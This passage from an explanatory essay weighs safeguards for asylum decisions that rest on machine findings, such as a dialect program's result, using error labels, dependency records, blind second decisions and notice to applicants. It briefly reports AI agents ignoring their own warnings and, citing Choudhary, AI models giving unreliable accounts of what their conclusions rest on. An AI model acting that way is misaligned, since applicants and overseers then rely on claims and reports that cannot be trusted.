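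Separating the roles also loses anything the interviewer remembers that isn't in the file. It makes more sense to have one person check a machine finding and another decide credibility than to divide every part of a case among different people.

### Labels that state how often a finding is wrong

A label can stop officials from mistaking an uncertain result for a fact. "She is not from the region" would become "A program classified her speech as not from the region. It gives this result for 15% of people who are from there and 85% of people who are not." The label would also give the likelihood ratio of 0.18 and a reference number that stays with every copy. An official who saw the same reference number in the language report and the case summary would know that both described one result.

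A label can mislead if its error rate does not apply to the person. BAMF's single average for Arabic probably has this problem. If the invented program misclassified 40% of people who speak this applicant's dialect, the ratio would be 0.47 and the properly weighed claim would stand at 89%, not 76%. The accuracy figures that the EU's AI Act will require might also be averages of this kind. A label should show which people and recordings the error rate covers, with the ratio left blank if nobody knows it.

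Officials may also ignore the label. Kassin and Sommers's experiment with mock jurors suggests that giving people a specific reason to distrust evidence can lead them to discount it. But Dror argues that people cannot remove bias by willpower and that trying to may strengthen it. A label that reads only "treat with caution" would leave officials relying on willpower.

AI agents can ignore warnings too, even their own, as the agent that verified the gyms did. One existing defence listed in *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is to tag agent-written text so that later agents do not mistake it for something else. Software can go further and refuse to store a claim that has no source.

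In Wang and colleagues' study of 95 failed runs, an AI annotator rated provenance, the record of where a statement came from, as the most direct remedy in 20 runs, more than any other control. According to the same annotator, an independent judge that read the evidence other agents had neglected could have helped in more runs, 70 in all. These ratings are opinions about what would have helped, because nobody reran the agents with the controls in place.

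### Checking the first statement against its source

Singh and Pawar's experiment with planted figures suggests that a gate at the first handoff can catch a mistake before anyone builds on it. In the dialect case, it would catch a summary that changed "the program classified her speech as not from the region" to "she is not from the region".

Checking the summary against the language report would not catch the program's mistake, because the two could match perfectly. Someone would have to go back to the recording, probably with a linguist's help. A gate should therefore use the earliest source available, so a translated statement should be compared with the applicant's original words, not with another English version.

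Gates can also miss omissions. A checker that looks for each sentence of an interview summary in the transcript will pass the two arrest dates without noticing the missing explanation. A second check should start from the important passages in the transcript and verify that the summary represents them.

To save time, an office could start with the statements that count against the applicant and have someone read the parts of the transcript around them. That person would find the explanation for the two dates if it came soon after them, but might miss it if it came 20 pages later.

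### Recording what each conclusion rests on

Withdrawing a finding is easy if it appears on only one line of a file, but tracing everything that depends on it is harder. Computer scientists have been writing programs for this since the 1970s. These programs, called truth maintenance systems, record the reasons for conclusions but do not establish whether those conclusions are true.

The system that Doyle described in 1979 stores a justification for each conclusion and marks the conclusion "in" (believed) or "out" (not believed). When a justification fails, the system reconsiders whatever depended on it. A conclusion marked "out" lacks support but may still be true.

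de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, instead labelled each conclusion with the sets of assumptions that would support it. A program could then compare several possibilities at once without undoing one to explore another. This suited the search for faults in electronic circuits. The program assumes that each component works and calculates what a meter should show. If the predictions conflict, the labels identify the components whose assumptions led to the conflict, and conclusions that do not depend on those components remain usable.

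Under this method, a conclusion stands as long as at least one of its supporting sets contains nothing that has been withdrawn. Suppose that in the dialect case, a border record also suggests that the applicant came from elsewhere, and the interviewer asked harder questions because of the dialect result.

| Conclusion | Supporting sets | If someone withdraws the dialect result |
|---|---|---|
| She is not from the region | {dialect result}, {border record} | Stands on the border record alone |
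| The card is probably forged | {dialect result} | Reopens |
| Her answers about streets were vague | {interview and dialect result} | Reopens |
| The scar fits her account | {medical examination} | Stands |

The systems track whether a conclusion has support but not how much, so they can't settle the case. An official would still have to decide whether the border record is strong enough on its own.

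*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested dependency records on AI agents that publish software. Before publishing a program, an agent checks that it is safe and remembers the result, which may depend on a digital key. Much later, someone announces that the key is no longer valid but does not list the programs that rely on it.

The researchers' system, Tether, records what each result depends on when the agent checks it. If any of that support fails, Tether changes the result from "passed" to "unsettled", so the agent has to check again. Agents using Tether published only 0.3% of the programs that had failed for this kind of reason, compared with 62% for agents that remembered only separate facts. They also needed 37% fewer checks than checking everything would have required. Cancelling every past result after any failure was as safe as Tether but needed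 32% more checks.

Tether did worse when users described the links in a different session from the check, letting through between 9.4% and 22.1% of the failing programs. For the same reason, an official should record the reasons for a doubt when it arises, instead of reconstructing them months later for a refusal letter.

However, dependency records have a serious weakness in casework, because they miss influences that officials don't notice. *MemTX* (2026), which describes another memory system for AI agents, acknowledges that the system never repairs a derivation that nobody wrote down. An official can easily note that a case summary used the language report. But an official who doesn't notice that the dialect result made the cousin's letter seem less convincing will not list that result as a reason for doubting the letter.

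In *Keep Your Receipts*, Choudhary (2026) found that AI models also give unreliable accounts of what their conclusions rest on. The experiment used a database that a model had built from 300 cancer research abstracts, 61 of them from retracted papers. For each item, the model listed the sources that would be enough to support it, a list Choudhary calls a receipt.

Choudhary tested each receipt by removing the withdrawn evidence and asking the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion. In the two main tests, receipts for whole summaries were wrong about two-thirds of the time, nearly always because the summary was kept when the model would no longer have written it. This happened because a source for one sentence counted as support for the whole summary. When the model gave each sentence its own receipt, the receipts were right in 100% of the scored cases in one test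 and 88% in the other.

The tests covered only 7 and 25 summaries, and they measured whether the model would write something again, not whether the evidence justified it. Still, a refusal letter that lists six documents at the end of a long paragraph has the same problem as a receipt for a whole summary. If the official cited a source for each sentence, it would be much easier to see what a withdrawal affects.

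Choudhary's results also limit what an office can learn by rerunning its software. Two databases built from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items, nearly five times the 6,248 differences after removing the retracted papers. If an office deleted a dialect result and reran its summary program, the new summary would be free of that result. But comparing it with the old one might not show what the result had changed, because rerunning the program could also change the summary.

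A log of when officials first saw a finding identifies the later judgments that might depend on it, without relying on the officials to know what influenced them. *TRACE* (2026) similarly distinguishes possible from confirmed problems for AI agents. One step searches broadly for statements that new information might affect, and another checks whether they actually conflict with it. For example, a changed destination may invalidate a travel recommendation, but a conversation about trains does not invalidate an itinerary.

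If the official rated all four items in the dialect case after seeing the result, withdrawing the result should trigger a review of all four. If the official rated them before seeing it, only the ratings changed afterwards need review. Sequential unmasking therefore makes a dependency record more reliable and less work to use.

*Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) allows an AI system to keep a belief after a rollback only if the belief never depended on the faulty premise, or if the system has derived it again without that premise. For an asylum file, this would require someone who has not seen the dialect result to rate the affected items again.

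The office should also keep the old version of a finding, because an appeal judge would need to see what the official had relied on. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, mark outdated memories with states such as "needs verification" and "superseded" instead of deleting them. In their test of 300 questions, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11 when these marks no longer spread to dependent memories, but chance could explain the difference. They had also supplied the links between memories, so the test does not show that a system could find those links itself.

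*MemTX* reverses an agent's actions where possible and logs the rest, such as a refund already paid, as irreversible. Removing an applicant from the country might also be irreversible, so an office should resolve doubtful findings before taking that step.

### A sample record

*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recommends keeping each claim's source, object, version and reason, and any unresolved checks. The invented record below is from a chain of AI agents that prepares an asylum file for an official. It adds the fields that the other designs need.

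| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | F-07, version 1 |
| Statement | The program classified the applicant's speech as not from the claimed region |
| Bears on | Region of origin |
| Source | Telephone recording A-02, 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| Produced by | Dialect program, release 4, on 3 March |
| Error rates | Same result for 15% of people from the region and 85% of others; no separate figure for her dialect |
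| Likelihood ratio | 0.18, provisional |
| Withheld from | Agent assessing the medical report |
| First seen by | Deciding official, 12 March at 15:30, after rating four other items |
| Used in | Last five interview questions on 12 March; case summary of 16 March, paragraph 4 |
| Notice | Sent 13 March; reply due 10 April |
| Unresolved checks | Language expert to assess a longer recording |
| Status | Needs verification |

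If the language expert finds that the program was wrong, someone changes the status to "withdrawn" and adds the reason. Software can then list paragraph 4, the answers to the last five questions, and every credibility rating the official entered or changed after 15:30 on 12 March. Until someone reviews these, the next agent should receive them marked "unsettled".

### Deciding the same case twice

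Two officials can decide the same case without seeing each other's notes, one using the complete file and the other using a copy without the machine finding or anything derived from it. Comparing their decisions can reveal an influence that neither official would notice.

In the dialect case, the official without the result arrives at 95%, and weighing the result properly would lower that to 76%. If the official with the result arrives at 15%, the gap from 76% suggests that the result also changed how that official read the other evidence. The file without the result also shows what an official would have decided without the finding. The American courts had to guess this in their appeals over mistranslations.

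Comparing one pair of officials proves little because officials also disagree for ordinary reasons. To measure the finding's influence, an office would also need pairs in which both officials read identical files. If those pairs disagreed in 20% of cases and pairs with one altered file disagreed in 30%, the office would need roughly 300 pairs of each kind for a good chance of detecting the difference. Some of the extra disagreement would be legitimate, because a reliable finding should change some decisions.

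Forensic laboratories already use blind second examinations, though both examiners see the same evidence. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* reports 40 such verifications of firearms evidence at a laboratory in Houston. The examiners reached different conclusions in eight, but agreed in all eight after discussing their reasons, so no case needed a third examiner. An asylum office that used this method should keep a record of both original decisions, because one official might give way to a more confident colleague.

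The Houston laboratory also tests its staff with cases that they believe are real but that have known answers. The programme was expensive to start, but preparing the samples afterwards cost little except in toxicology. An asylum office could do something similar with invented files, adding a false dialect result to half of them. The office would know the right answer for each file, which it almost never does for real applicants.

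Deciding every case twice would be slow and expensive. An office could instead have a second official decide without seeing the machine finding only when the finding counts against the applicant and the first official intends to refuse. If the second official would grant protection, a third should take the second official's ratings and then weigh the finding once. Automatically following the second decision would ignore any value the finding had. Deciding a random sample of cases twice would be enough to estimate the finding's average influence, but would not protect applicants outside the sample.

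### Telling the person before drawing a conclusion

Notice gives the finding to the applicant, who is the person most likely to know why it is wrong. In the dialect case, she might explain that she was raised by a grandmother from another region. If the program gives the same result for 60% of local people with that kind of upbringing, the likelihood ratio rises from 0.18 to 0.71 and the probability of the claim rises from 76% to 93%. The other designs would bring out this explanation only if someone happened to ask about her childhood.

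The applicant's explanation has to reach an official who can still be persuaded. If the applicant first learns of the finding from a refusal letter, the office has already drawn its conclusion. The British tax authority made a similar mistake with child benefit. It now hears from families first, but it changed several other checks around the same time, so its later results cannot show how much hearing from them first helped.

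An applicant told only that "a language test raised doubts" would have little to answer. She needs the recording, the program's output and its error rate, much as Justice Battista required full disclosure about photographs in Canada. BAMF's concern that applicants might practise a different accent is weaker once the office has made the recording.

Giving applicants notice of a program's finding takes time, and some will use it to prepare a false explanation. Notice can also create new evidence against a truthful applicant, who may have no idea why the program misclassified her. Her failure to explain the result should therefore carry almost no weight. Otherwise the official would count the same result twice, first as the program's finding and then as her inability to answer it.

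### When a machine finding needs support

Under a corroboration rule, a machine finding alone could not justify disbelief. In the dialect case, the four other items all favour the applicant, so the rule would block a refusal even if the official considered the program infallible. It would still block the refusal if the official treated all four items as neutral, because neutral items do not support disbelief.

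An official who went further and called the card a forgery would appear to have corroboration, even if the dialect result had prompted that suspicion. Germany's stricter rule gives a dialect result no evidential value, but it has the same weakness because the result can still influence the interview. Corroboration should therefore count only if the person who recorded it had not yet seen the finding, or if it rests on something others can verify, such as a false serial number.

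Such a rule will sometimes protect people who are not telling the truth. Suppose 100 truthful and 100 untruthful applicants have no useful evidence beyond the program's result. The program flags 15 of the truthful applicants and 85 of the others as not from the region. The rule protects the 15, but it also prevents officials from disbelieving the 85 because of that result. If a one in ten chance of being truthful were enough for an applicant to be believed, the rule would make no difference here, because each flagged applicant has a 15% chance.

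An office could reduce this drawback by getting a second opinion on the recording. Suppose a language expert, who is wrong 10% of the time whether or not the applicant is from the region, also concludes that an applicant is not from there. If the expert's mistakes are unrelated to the program's, the chance that the applicant is telling the truth falls from 15% to 2%. But if the expert knew the program's answer beforehand, the second opinion might add very little.
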